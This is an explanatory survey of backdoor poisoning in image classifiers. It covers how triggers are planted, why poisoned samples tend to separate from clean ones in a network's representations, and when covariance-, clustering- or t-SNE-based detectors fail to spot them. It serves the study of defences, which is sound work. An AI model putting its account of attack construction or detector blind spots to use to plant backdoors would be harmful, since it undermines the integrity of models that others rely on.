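# Why poisoned and clean samples separate in a neural network's representations, and when they do not

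## Backdoor poisoning, representations and what it means to separate

Backdoor poisoning is an attack in which someone alters a small part of a training set so that the trained model produces an output the attacker chose when an input contains a hidden trigger, and otherwise behaves normally. The trigger is a pattern or change that the attacker can add to an input, such as a sticker on a road sign, a particular pair of glasses on a face, or a few coloured pixels in a photograph. Researchers have studied the attack mostly on image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. They have found that in many of these networks, the internal representations of the altered training pictures are separate from those of untouched pictures with the same label, a side effect the attacker did not intend. A family of methods for cleaning training sets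 relies on this gap, so it matters why the gap arises and whether an attacker can close it.

### Planting a backdoor

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, give a very simple example. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten equal classes, drew a small red square on a random 1% of them, and changed the label of every marked picture to class 0. A network trained on this data in the usual way learns to associate the red square with class 0, because all 500 marked pictures have that label. An attacker can then add the square to a picture of something else and expect the network to classify it as class 0.

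Here class 0 is the target class, the 500 marked pictures are the poisoned samples, and the poison rate is 1%. All 500 end up in class 0, and about 50 of them belonged to it originally, so the class now holds roughly 4,950 clean pictures and 500 poisoned ones. The poisoned share is therefore about 9% within the target class, which is the share that matters when someone searches the training set class by class.

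The attacker wants a high attack success rate, which is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) counts only test inputs from other classes, since a model without a backdoor can also assign target-class inputs to the target class. The attacker also wants the model to stay accurate on clean inputs. The usual check, accuracy on held-out examples, then misses the backdoor because those examples contain no triggers.

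Backdoor attacks can succeed with little loss of accuracy on clean data. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted a one-pixel trigger in a classifier of handwritten digits, once for each of the 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and sometimes fell slightly, while at most 0.09% of the triggered digits did not get the false label. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, poisoned CIFAR-10 with 150 patched pictures and got 99.9% attack success at 91.5% clean accuracy, against 92.0% for an unpoisoned network. Another attack in the same comparison had 92.1% clean accuracy, above the unpoisoned network, so a defender can infer very little from a difference of this size. More recent attacks also preserve clean accuracy. *Eminence*, the method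 of *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025), reaches at least 90% attack success and lowers clean accuracy by less than 0.5%.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) exactly solves a two-class model with a single trainable nonlinear feature. It finds that clean accuracy changes only with the square of the poisoned fraction, so halving a small amount of poison reduces the change in accuracy to about a quarter. To first order, the poison shifts the margins of the two clean classes by opposite amounts, and the effects on accuracy cancel. The proof covers two symmetric bell-shaped clouds of data and does not extend to a deep network trained on photographs, but the measurements above are consistent with it.

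### Kinds of attack

Attacks differ first in how the trigger enters the picture. A patch attack, the kind that Gu and colleagues introduced, overwrites a few pixels at a fixed place. A blended attack, from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixes a faint second image *k* into the whole picture *x*, giving α*k* + (1 − α)*x* with a small α. A warping attack adds no content at all and bends the picture slightly and smoothly, as Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, do with one fixed deformation for every image. (Their attacker also controls the training process, which is more than poisoning strictly allows.)

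Attacks also differ in whether they change the labels. The red-square example is a dirty-label attack, since most of the marked pictures carry the wrong label. A clean-label attack marks only pictures that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels alone. Simply adding the trigger to these pictures hardly works, because the network can recognise them from their ordinary content without learning the trigger. Turner and colleagues therefore distort the pictures first, just enough to make them hard to classify, so that the trigger becomes easier to learn than the content. Clean-label attacks can now succeed with very few poisoned pictures. In *Checkerboard* (2026), 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures, 0.04% of the training set, are enough for up to 95.72% attack success.

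A source-specific attack works only when the trigger appears on pictures from chosen classes. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) do this in *Demon in the Variant* by adding cover images, which are pictures from other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. Most attacks are all-to-one, meaning they send every triggered input to a single label. In an all-to-all attack, the false label depends on the true one. For example, Gu and colleagues trained the network to classify each triggered digit *i* as *i* + 1.

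According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), dirty-label poisons are often the easiest kind to catch with filters that examine the network's internal activity.

### The representation and the layer on top of it

A classifier of this kind has two parts. The feature extractor *f* takes a picture *x* through many layers and puts out a vector *h* = *f*(*x*), which may have thousands of entries. This vector is the representation, and unless another layer is named it comes from the last hidden layer. On top sits a single linear layer, which gives each class *c* the score

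*s*<sub>*c*</sub> = *w*<sub>*c*</sub> · *h* + *b*<sub>*c*</sub>,

where *w*<sub>*c*</sub> is a learned weight vector and *b*<sub>*c*</sub> a learned constant. The class with the highest score is the prediction. All the work of recognising things happens in *f*, and the last step only compares weighted sums.

This split lets us write down what a trigger has to do. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) models the representation of a triggered picture as *f*(*x*) + δ, where *f*(*x*) is the clean representation and δ is a perturbation. We call δ the trigger shift, and it may vary from picture to picture. Suppose the network scores a clean picture of a horse higher for "horse" than for the target class *t*. For the attack to work on that picture, (*w*<sub>*t*</sub> − *w*<sub>horse</sub>) · δ has to exceed the lead of "horse" over *t*, and the target must overtake any other class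 in the same way. These inequalities are the only requirement, so the shift can carry the picture any distance past the boundary, either to where the clean pictures of the target class lie or to somewhere else on the target's side.

### Three meanings of "separate"

Researchers who report that poisoned and clean samples separate in representation space may mean any of three things, and they often don't distinguish between them.

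Linear separability means that a flat boundary exists with the poisoned samples of the target class on one side and the clean samples on the other. Qi and colleagues look for this boundary by giving the true poisoned/clean labels to a support vector machine, a standard method for finding the flat boundary with the widest margin. A defender doesn't have these labels, and so may not be able to find the boundary even if it exists.

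Linear separability can also mean very little. If points are scattered without special alignments, a flat boundary can separate almost any division of them into two groups, as long as the number of points is well below twice the number of dimensions. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) analyses CIFAR-10 representations with 4,096 dimensions and 5,000 clean samples per class. If those samples were scattered this way, a flat boundary could separate 500 randomly chosen images from the rest. Real representations are concentrated in fewer dimensions, so this comparison overstates the problem, but a boundary that separates the samples used to find it is weak evidence until it also separates new ones.

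A second meaning is that the samples form visible clusters, so that someone without the labels would see two clumps with relatively empty space between them. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) show pictures in which a poisoned class breaks into two clumps and an unpoisoned class does not. Asking a clustering algorithm for two clusters is not a test by itself because, as they point out, the k-means algorithm they use returns two clusters whether or not there is any poison.

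The remaining meaning concerns averages. It requires the mean of the poisoned group to lie so far from the mean of the clean group that the difference shows in the covariance, the matrix that records how much the representations vary in each direction. Let ε be the poisoned share of the target class, Δ the difference between the two means, and Σ<sub>clean</sub> and Σ<sub>poison</sub> the covariances of the two groups. The covariance of the whole class is then

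(1 − ε) Σ<sub>clean</sub> + ε Σ<sub>poison</sub> + ε(1 − ε) ΔΔ<sup>T</sup>.

The last term, which comes from the poison, adds variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along the line between the means and none at right angles to it. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) prove in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* that if neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, and ‖Δ‖² is at least 6σ²/ε, then a cut-off along the direction of greatest variance misplaces less than a fraction ε of each group. They call such groups spectrally separable. In the red-square example, where ε is about 9%, the means would need to be about 8σ apart to meet this condition. If only 1% of the class were poisoned, they would need to be about 24σ apart. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so groups with a smaller gap may also be separable.

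A flat boundary between poisoned and clean samples doesn't guarantee that they form clusters or that their means visibly differ. If a plane cuts a ball of evenly spread points into two unequal pieces and we call the smaller one "poisoned", the plane separates the pieces perfectly. But there is no gap between them, and someone without the labels would have no reason to cut there.

Algorithms can miss poisoned samples even when a clear gap separates them from clean ones. Suppose the clean samples have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in the direction perpendicular to it, and the poisoned 5% of the class is shifted by 6 units in the narrow direction. A boundary halfway across the gap would misclassify only about one sample in 700 on either side. But the poison adds just 1.7 to the variance of 1 in the narrow direction, while the variance in the wide direction is 100. The direction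 of greatest variance is therefore the wide one, which doesn't distinguish poisoned samples from clean ones. An algorithm that looks for two compact groups will also miss the poison, because cutting the wide direction in half produces more compact groups than separating poisoned from clean samples. The guarantee of Tran and colleagues would require a gap of about 110 units.

Hayase and colleagues report that this is common in practice. In one of their CIFAR-10 experiments, the poisoned samples are indistinguishable from the clean ones when projected onto the two directions of greatest variance, but distinguishable when projected onto the two directions that best separate them, along which the representations vary less. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) gives a formal example of this. All the poisoned samples lie at a single point that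 meets the paper's condition for being well separated, but projection onto the direction of greatest variance still places them near the centre of the clean group.

### The latent separability assumption

Qi and colleagues named and precisely stated the working assumption behind the detectors, latent separability. It concerns a network trained on the poisoned data and the representations of all training samples labelled *c*, for each class *c*. The assumption is that poisoned and clean samples form separate clusters in the target class, while the samples of every other class form a single homogeneous cluster. A detector that uses the covariance needs a stronger condition than this. Finding a boundary between poisoned and clean samples when we already know which are which is not enough to show that they form separate clusters.

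A defender who does not know the target class depends on the clause about the other classes. If ordinary classes also split, say because a class of birds mixes gulls in flight with ostriches in grass, a split is no longer a sign of poison. The clause also assumes that there are untouched classes to compare with, but in an all-to-all attack there may be none, since every class can be a target. The first half of the assumption is an observed pattern with exceptions. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* sorts backdoored models into those whose poisoned and clean representations separate and those whose do not.

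It is odd that poisoned and clean samples tend to separate. Training minimises an average loss, and the loss for each sample depends only on the network's output and the label. A poisoned image of a horse and a clean image of the target class have the same label, so the loss would be just as low if the network mapped both to the same point. Late in training, the representations of all samples in a class even tend to move closer together, which is known as neural collapse.

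Chen and colleagues' intuition is that the network gives both pictures the same answer for different reasons, which should be evident in its activations. This makes it plausible that the early layers process the two pictures differently, but it does not explain why the difference should survive into the last hidden layer, where only the label still matters. With ten classes, the differences between the weight vectors *w*<sub>*c*</sub> span at most nine dimensions. If the linear layer is held fixed, shifting the poisoned samples in a direction orthogonal to that span changes neither the predictions nor the loss. Within the span, the loss falls as the score for the right label rises relative to the others, and one tight group can reach a high score as easily as two. The training objective therefore does not require two groups within a class.

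## What has been measured in poisoned networks

The gap between poisoned and clean samples forms inside the network. Tran and colleagues took 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 500 poisoned ones with the same label, and projected first their raw pixels and then their late-layer representations onto the direction of greatest variance. The two groups overlapped in the pixels but were clearly separated in the representations. They overlapped in the pixels because a small mark changes a picture far less than two pictures with the same label differ from each other.

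They also found that adding marked aeroplanes to the bird class shifted its mean representation by 6.2 units, and adding marked cars to the cat class shifted that mean by 7.3. If each class received 500 poisoned pictures, as in the projections, then one sample in eleven was poisoned, and the mean of the poisoned samples must have been eleven times as far from the clean mean as the class mean shifted. That distance is about 68 units for the birds and 81 for the cats, nearly as far as the clean means lie from zero (79 and 89). The largest singular value, which grows with the spread along the direction of greatest variance, rose by 35% for the birds and 85% for the cats, while the next two rose by only 4% to 17%. We would expect this if the poison mainly adds a second group, displaced in one direction.

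The gap is also large compared with some ordinary differences between classes. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class and poisoned it with marked cars. The direction of greatest variance still separated the cars from the pets, even though the class also contained a natural division between cats and dogs.

### The silhouette score

A common measure of how well two groups separate is the silhouette score, which Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, introduced for judging the results of cluster analysis. For a sample *i*, let *a*(*i*) be its average distance to the other members of its own group, and *b*(*i*) its average distance to the members of the other group. Its silhouette is

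*s*(*i*) = (*b*(*i*) − *a*(*i*)) / max(*a*(*i*), *b*(*i*)),

and the score of the whole set is the average over all samples. A sample that is alone in its group gets zero by convention.

If two clean samples are at positions 0 and 1 on a line and a poisoned one is at 5, the clean sample at 0 has *a* = 1 and *b* = 5, so its silhouette is 4/5 = 0.8. The one at 1 has *a* = 1 and *b* = 4, which gives 0.75. The poisoned sample is alone in its group and gets 0, so the score is (0.8 + 0.75 + 0)/3, or about 0.52. If we move the poisoned sample to 2, the score drops to 0.17. If we move it to 0.5, the score is −0.33, because each clean sample is now closer to the poisoned sample than to the other clean one. Scores range from −1 to 1, and a random division of a large class gives a score near 0.

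### Six attacks on one network

Qi and colleagues used this score to compare six standard attacks on CIFAR-10. They trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier with a 64-dimensional representation, from scratch on each poisoned training set. Each attack put 150 poisoned pictures into the target class, which is 0.3% of the training set and about 3% of the class. They used the true split between poisoned and clean samples to compute the target class's silhouette score, and averaged it over three training runs.

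| Attack | Silhouette score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.47 | 99.9% |
| Dynamic (a different trigger for each picture) | 0.44 | 97.5% |
| Clean-label | 0.40 | 93.6% |
| Invisible, sample-specific | 0.39 | 95.3% |
| Source-specific patch | 0.29 | 96.5% |
| Blended image | 0.26 | 89.0% |

Since about 97% of the samples in the class are clean, the score mostly reflects how much farther a clean sample is from the poisoned samples than from other clean samples. If the ratio of these two distances were the same for every clean sample, a score of 0.47 would mean that the poisoned samples are about 1.9 times as far away as the other clean samples, and a score of 0.26 would mean about 1.35 times. So even the patch attack does not produce two tight, widely separated clusters.

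All six scores are well above zero. The clean-label result is particularly informative because the poisoned pictures come from the target class and still score 0.40. In a dirty-label attack, most poisoned pictures show something other than the target class, and this alone might separate them from the clean ones. The clean-label attack is not a perfect control, because the attacker distorts the pictures to make them hard to recognise. The ranking is less certain than the overall pattern, because it comes from one architecture and Qi and colleagues do not give the spread between runs. The difference between 0.39 and 0.40 therefore means little.

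Two groups can also have a low silhouette score and still be easy to tell apart. In the earlier example of poison shifted along the narrow direction of a class, a flat boundary separates the groups almost perfectly, but the score is only about 0.17 because the distances between samples depend mostly on the wide direction. This may partly explain why the detector of Hayase and colleagues removed 96% of the blended poison even though that poison had a low score.

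For some attacks, Qi and colleagues also plotted each sample's distance from the flat boundary they had fitted. With about 5,000 samples in only 64 dimensions, a clear split between poisoned and clean samples is very unlikely to arise by chance.

### What t-SNE plots can show

Much of the other evidence is visual. For three more attacks, which use warping, reflections and wave patterns as triggers, Qi and colleagues show the separation only in plots made with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. These attacks also needed more poisoned samples, 2% of the training set.

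For each sample *i*, t-SNE gives every other sample *j* a weight proportional to exp(−*d*<sub>*ij*</sub>²/2σ<sub>*i*</sub>²), where *d*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the distance between them, and scales the weights to sum to 1. It sets σ<sub>*i*</sub> for each sample so that all samples have about the same effective number of neighbours. It then moves points on the page until a similar set of weights, computed from distances on the page, matches the original weights as closely as it can.

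A t-SNE plot is good at showing clusters that exist in the data. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* that the method can recover well-separated clusters. t-SNE does not use the poison labels, so if the poisoned points gather in one part of the plot, that is evidence that they are near one another in some sense. A random 3% of the class would be scattered.

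But the plot doesn't show how wide the gap is. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that for any clustered data set, we can find another with exactly the same possible t-SNE plots but a silhouette score smaller by any factor we choose. This is because adding the same constant to every squared distance shrinks all of a sample's weights by the same factor, which the scaling cancels. Suppose samples are 1 unit apart within a group and 3 units apart between groups, which gives a silhouette score of 0.67. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes these distances to about 10.05 and 10.44, which lowers the score to 0.04, but the plot can stay the same.

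A t-SNE plot with no separate poison cluster is also weak evidence that poisoned and clean samples overlap in the network's representations. Bergam and colleagues proved that in a finished t-SNE plot of a large data set, a single outlier can't be much farther from the remaining points than about 3.3 times their width, however extreme it is in the data. In an experiment with 5,050 financial transactions, 50 were fraudulent, about the same proportion as poisoned samples in a target class with 1% poison. t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the rest, while a projection onto the directions of greatest variance kept most of them apart.

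A silhouette score or a fitted boundary is better evidence because it is computed from the original representations. The silhouette score changes when a constant is added to every squared distance, and it can be compared across attacks. The two measures also partly compensate for each other's weaknesses. A boundary can find a narrow gap that average distances hide, and groups split by a meaningless boundary are unlikely to have a high silhouette score. Both measures need the true poisoned/clean labels, which a defender lacks.

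### Training with and without labels

In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested whether the separation depends on the labels. They poisoned CIFAR-10 with a patch attack and, separately, with a clean-label attack. On each poisoned set, they trained the same kind of network once with ordinary supervised training and once with SimCLR, a self-supervised method that ignores labels. SimCLR makes two randomly altered copies of each picture and trains the network to give them similar representations, while pushing the representations of different pictures apart.

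After supervised training, the poisoned samples of both attacks formed their own cluster. After self-supervised training, the patched pictures lay near clean pictures of their true class, while the clean-label pictures spread over several areas. Huang and colleagues attribute this spread to the distortions in the clean-label pictures, which make them resemble other classes to a network but not to a person.

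Both networks saw the same patches on the same pictures, so the pictures alone do not explain why only the supervised network separated them. Labels matter because they make the patch useful for the training task. In supervised training, the patch is the one thing that the poisoned pictures of horses, ships and frogs have in common, and it predicts their label perfectly. In SimCLR, which uses no labels, recognising the patch does not help the network tell one patched picture from another.

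These plots have the weaknesses of all t-SNE plots, but another result from Huang and colleagues does not depend on them. They froze the self-supervised features and trained only the final layers on all the labels, including the false ones. Across four attacks, the attack success rate was between 5% and 12%, compared with 98% to 100% after ordinary training. The final layers mostly failed to learn the backdoor because little in the features distinguished poisoned samples from clean ones. Clean accuracy also fell, from about 94% to about 82%, so the features were worse in general.

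A more serious problem is that the self-supervised training differed in more than the labels. It also used much stronger random alterations, including crops, colour changes and blurring, which can damage a patch of 2 × 2 pixels. Huang and colleagues give this damage as one reason their defence works. The network may have ignored the patch because it was often missing or unrecognisable.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, largely avoid this problem by using a trigger that strengthens certain frequencies across the whole picture and survives the alterations. They added it only to pictures of the target class. With SimCLR, the backdoor worked on 98.3% of triggered CIFAR-10 pictures, so the network had learned the trigger without labels.

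They then looked at the nearest neighbours of clean target-class pictures, in a pool with equal numbers of poisoned pictures and pictures from each class. After supervised training, poisoned pictures were about as rare among these neighbours as pictures from an unrelated class, even though the poisoned pictures showed the same kind of object as the clean ones and had the same label. After self-supervised training they were much more common. In one case, on the 100-class data set CIFAR-100, they made up about 31% of the neighbours, as many as the target class itself. This measurement, made in the original space, supports the conclusion that labels help cause the separation. Qi and colleagues also say that pictures with a trigger and a correct label do not cause it, but they give no separate measurement of this.

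But poisoned samples can group together without labels. Li and colleagues found that after SimCLR training, triggered pictures were closer to one another than pictures in any clean class were to each other. Presumably they formed a dense cluster inside or beside the target class. So labels seem to affect whether poisoned samples move away from the class they resemble, but a trigger that survives the random alterations can be enough to group them.

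### Two informal explanations

Qi and colleagues offer two intuitions for the separation. One, taken from Tran and colleagues, is that the trigger produces a very strong signal. A poisoned image of a horse still looks like a horse, but the network must put it in the target class. It therefore learns a response to the trigger strong enough to override everything else in the image, and this response appears only in poisoned samples.

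The other is that the network learns a separate shortcut rule, which classifies poisoned samples by the trigger regardless of what the picture shows. Recognising birds and recognising a red square are then unrelated tasks with the same output, and nothing in training makes their representations similar.

In their simplest forms, the two explanations make different predictions about the trigger shift. If the trigger adds a strong signal to an otherwise normal representation, it should shift every picture by roughly the same δ. A poisoned horse and a poisoned ship would then differ as much as a clean horse and a clean ship do, and the poisoned group would be as spread out as the classes it came from. A stronger signal should also produce a wider gap between poisoned and clean samples. If the network uses a shortcut, the poisoned horse and ship should end up in nearly the same place. The shift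 would then differ between pictures, because they start from different places, and the poisoned group would be compact. The shortcut explanation does not predict the size of the gap, because it implies only that training does not push the network to close it.

Li and colleagues estimated how much information the representation of a triggered picture shares with that of the same picture without the trigger. In supervised training, as they made the trigger stronger, the attack success rate rose to about 100% and the shared information fell to its minimum. A constant shift would have preserved this information, so the result favours the shortcut explanation over the simplest strong-signal one. It is not decisive, because a network that mapped everything with the target label to a single point would also lose the information, yet would show no separation. The strongest triggers may also have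 hidden part of the picture.

The source-specific attack's training set includes 150 pictures that have the trigger but keep their correct labels. The shortcut "trigger means target class" gives the wrong answer on all of them, so the network also has to use the rest of the picture. The silhouette score is lower than for the ordinary patch, as the shortcut explanation would suggest, but at 0.29 it is still well above zero. The strong-signal explanation also predicts a lower score, because a signal that overruled everything else would misclassify the same 150 pictures.

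The lengths of the representation vectors give some evidence that the trigger adds a strong signal. Adding a large shift to a vector usually makes it longer, and Tran and colleagues found that poisoned and clean representations differed somewhat in length. But the lengths overlapped substantially, and the direction of greatest variance separated the two groups much better.

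## The object manifold account

The strong-signal and shortcut explanations apply only to triggers. The object manifold account is more general. It starts with how networks separate any two kinds of object, and treats the trigger as another object to recognise. It comes from neuroscience research on how the brain recognises the same object from many views.

### Tangled and untangled objects

A dog looks different from every angle and in every light, and each view produces a different pattern of activity in a brain or an artificial network. The activity of *N* units can be described as a point in *N*-dimensional space, and the points for all views of the dog form its object manifold. DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, argue that recognition is hard because the manifolds of different objects start out tangled. In the eye's signals, the dog's manifold curves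 around those of other objects, so no flat boundary separates every view of the dog from every view of a cat. Later stages of the visual system gradually untangle the manifolds until a flat boundary can separate them. An image classifier has the same problem. Its last layer can draw only flat boundaries, so its earlier layers have to untangle the manifolds.

In their review *Neural population geometry*, Chung and Abbott (2021) point out that the field uses the word "manifold" loosely. In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks flat up close, whereas real data is a noisy cloud of points. In the loose sense, the clean pictures of a CIFAR-10 class also form a manifold. Chung and Abbott add that untangling can preserve other information, so a representation can separate dogs from cats and still record each animal's pose, position and size. A trace of the trigger could remain in the same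 way.

### Capacity, radius and dimension

Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017) made the idea quantitative in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*. They considered *P* manifolds in an *N*-dimensional space, each randomly labelled plus or minus, with all the points of a manifold sharing its label. They asked whether a flat boundary through the origin can separate the pluses from the minuses. When *P* and *N* are large, nearly every labelling is separable if *P*/*N* is below a critical value, called the manifold capacity α, and almost none is if *P*/*N* is above it.

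If each manifold is a single point, and we require every point to clear the boundary by a margin κ, the capacity α<sub>0</sub>(κ) is given by

1/α<sub>0</sub>(κ) = (1/√(2π)) ∫<sub>−∞</sub><sup>κ</sup> (*t* − κ)² *e*<sup>−*t*²/2</sup> d*t*.

With no margin, the integral is 1/2, so the capacity is two points per dimension, the same limit as in the discussion of linear separability. A margin of 1 lowers the capacity to about 0.52 points per dimension.

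Manifolds with some extent are harder to separate than points. If each has *D* dimensions and α is the capacity, 1/α lies between 1/2 and 1/2 + *D*. For ten-dimensional manifolds, the capacity is between 0.095 and 2, depending on their size and shape.

Chung and colleagues measure size and shape with what they call anchor points. Consider the boundary with the widest margin for a given labelling. For each manifold there is one point, either on it or within its convex hull (the smallest convex shape that contains it), that can stand in for the whole manifold. If we replaced every manifold with its anchor point, the best boundary would stay the same. A manifold's anchor point moves when the other manifolds move, so the theory averages over random arrangements of them. Let *s* be the vector from the manifold's centre to its anchor point, in units where the centre is at distance 1 from the origin.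 The manifold radius *R* and manifold dimension *D*<sub>M</sub> are then

*R*² = ⟨‖*s*‖²⟩ and *D*<sub>M</sub> = ⟨(*t* · *ŝ*)²⟩,

where the angle brackets denote the average, *ŝ* is the unit vector in the direction of *s*, and *t* is a random vector with independent, normally distributed entries that represents the combined influence of the other manifolds. For a small ball, these are just its ordinary radius and dimension. For a long, thin shape, *D*<sub>M</sub> can be much lower than the number of dimensions the shape occupies.

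For manifolds of high dimension, capacity with no required margin is approximately

α ≈ α<sub>0</sub>(*R*√*D*<sub>M</sub> / √(1 + *R*²)).

A manifold behaves like a single point that needs a margin. A boundary that clears the whole manifold must pass its centre at a distance that grows with the radius and with the number of directions in which the manifold can extend towards the boundary. The formula assumes that the manifold dimension is high, and Chung and colleagues find that about 5 is enough in practice. It also assumes that there are many manifolds, in random directions and with random labels.

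For example, manifolds of dimension 10 and radius 0.5 have an effective margin of 0.5 × √10/√1.25, or 1.41, and the capacity for points at that margin is 0.34. The table shows how the capacity changes with the radius and how many manifolds would fit in a layer with 512 units.

| Radius | Effective margin | Capacity | Manifolds in 512 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 | 0.17 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.34 | 172 |
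| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 420 |
| 0 (points) | 0 | 2 | 1,024 |

Reducing the radius from 1 to 0.5 doubles the number of manifolds that fit. Lowering the dimension also lets more fit, and Chung and Abbott note that large, low-dimensional manifolds can be as easy to separate as small, high-dimensional ones.

In a trained network, the manifolds don't lie in random directions. For example, the centres for cats and dogs may point in similar directions. *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues, 2021) defines centre correlation, which measures this similarity, as the average absolute correlation between pairs of manifold centres. Capacity is higher when centre correlation is low.

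In *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020) applied these measures to image classifiers of several designs. They found that capacity increases from layer to layer because the manifolds' radius, dimension and centre correlation all fall.

### The poisoned class as two manifolds

Pictures with a red square fit the definition of an object manifold fairly well. They all show the same object, the square, while the horse or ship behind it varies, as pose and lighting do for the dog. On this view, a poisoned network's target class is the union of two manifolds with the same label, one of clean pictures and one of poisoned pictures.

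By the covariance formula given earlier, the gap between the clean and poisoned means adds ε(1 − ε)*d*² to the class's variance along the line between them, where ε is the poisoned share of the class and *d* is the distance between the means. For Tran and colleagues' poisoned birds, this is about 380, which on its own would give the class a standard deviation of nearly 20 units along that line.

Capacity depends only on a manifold's convex hull, because a flat boundary with the whole manifold on one side also has the hull on that side. One poisoned picture at a distance *d* extends the hull as far as 500 pictures at the same place would. The loss of capacity therefore depends on how far away the poison is, whereas the variance grows with the poisoned share when that share is small.

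This loss may be small. As a rough stand-in for the union of two groups, take an ellipsoid and stretch it along one axis. By the formulas that Chung and colleagues give for ellipsoids, manifolds with 40 axes of radius 0.1 have a capacity of 0.81. If we stretch one axis to 0.4, the manifold radius doubles to about 0.21, but the manifold dimension drops from 40 to 12, and the capacity falls only to 0.72. That is a loss of 11% if every class is stretched, and of about 1% if only one class in ten is. A ten-class network can easily afford this. The ResNet-20 that Qi and colleagues used has 64 dimensions for ten classes, a load of only 0.16 manifolds per dimension. (Ten manifolds are too few for the theory to be exact, and the network needs only ten particular splits, not random ones.)

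The theory explains why a network would separate different classes, but not why one class would contain two groups. A network can have high capacity with two groups, because stretching the class's manifold across both reduces capacity very little. Merging them would raise it slightly, but training lowers the loss and does not maximise capacity, and the loss can be just as low for one group as for two.

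Under this account, if the network learns to recognise the trigger whatever the background, the poisoned manifold should become more compact in later layers, as other object manifolds do. Applying Cohen and colleagues' results to a poisoned class is an extrapolation, though, because they studied networks without backdoors.

### Neural collapse

Neural collapse seems to contradict the two-manifold picture. Gu, Javidi and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*, describe it as four tendencies that appear when training continues after the network has fitted all its training samples:

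- The representations of all samples in a class converge on the class mean.
- The class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and point as far apart as possible. With *K* classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(*K* − 1).
- The weight vectors of the last layer line up with the class means.
- The network's prediction becomes the class with the nearest mean.

The first tendency applies to every sample with the label, including the poisoned ones. If it were complete, the clean and poisoned groups would merge at a single point and the distance *d* would be zero.

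*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) uses this argument to claim that training drives poisoned samples towards the mean of the target class. The evidence comes from a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison. In a projection onto the two directions of greatest variance, triggered pictures from all the other classes move into a compact region near the target class. They are visibly less spread out than the clean classes, as the manifold account predicts. But Granziol does not quantify how close the triggered pictures are to the target class, and they could still form a separate group. The projection could also hide a gap in a third direction.

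Partial collapse can leave poisoned and clean samples separated. Suppose every sample in the class moves 90% of the way to the class mean. The class becomes much tighter relative to the distances between classes, but all the distances within it shrink by the same factor of ten. Their ratios stay the same, so the silhouette score does not change and the same kind of boundary still separates the two groups. Training merges the groups only if it shrinks the gap between them faster than it shrinks the spread within each.

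There is also a reason to expect this last step to be slow. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to a sample's representation is

Σ<sub>*c*</sub> (*p*<sub>*c*</sub> − *y*<sub>*c*</sub>) *w*<sub>*c*</sub>,

where *p*<sub>*c*</sub> is the probability the network gives to class *c*, and *y*<sub>*c*</sub> is 1 for the sample's label and 0 otherwise. Once the network gives a poisoned sample a probability of 0.999 for the target class, none of the coefficients exceeds 0.001 in size, and the loss exerts hardly any pull on the sample. It can stay where it is for a long time, even if that is far from the clean samples.

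Collapse can be far from complete. For example, the poisoned bird samples in Tran and colleagues' work were nearly as far from the clean mean as that mean was from zero.

Even without poisoned data, classes do not tighten steadily during training. In *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalisation* (2024), Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues trained a small network to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. The two class manifolds shrank and moved apart for the first 30 to 40 passes through the data, then slowly expanded and moved back towards each other, though they stayed more compact than at the start. The cause was about 800 hard examples, out of 8,192 digits, that the network still misclassified at the turning point. When the researchers removed these and trained again, the expansion disappeared. Removing the same number of random digits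 had hardly any effect. The experiment shows that a small share of the samples can determine how far a whole class contracts, although poisoned samples may not act like these hard examples, since a trigger is usually easy to learn.

### Measurements of collapse in backdoored networks

Gu, Javidi and colleagues measured collapse in networks with and without a backdoor, and conclude that backdoors weaken it. Their measure of the first tendency compares the spread within classes with the spread between class means, so full collapse would give zero. The clearest effect is on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes:

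| Data set | No poison | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 0.16 | – | 1.35 | 2.25 | 5.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.88 | – | – |

On CIFAR-10 they saw no significant difference. They count CIFAR-100 as a case of weaker collapse, but these figures hardly support that, since the value with 5% poison is slightly lower than the value with none.

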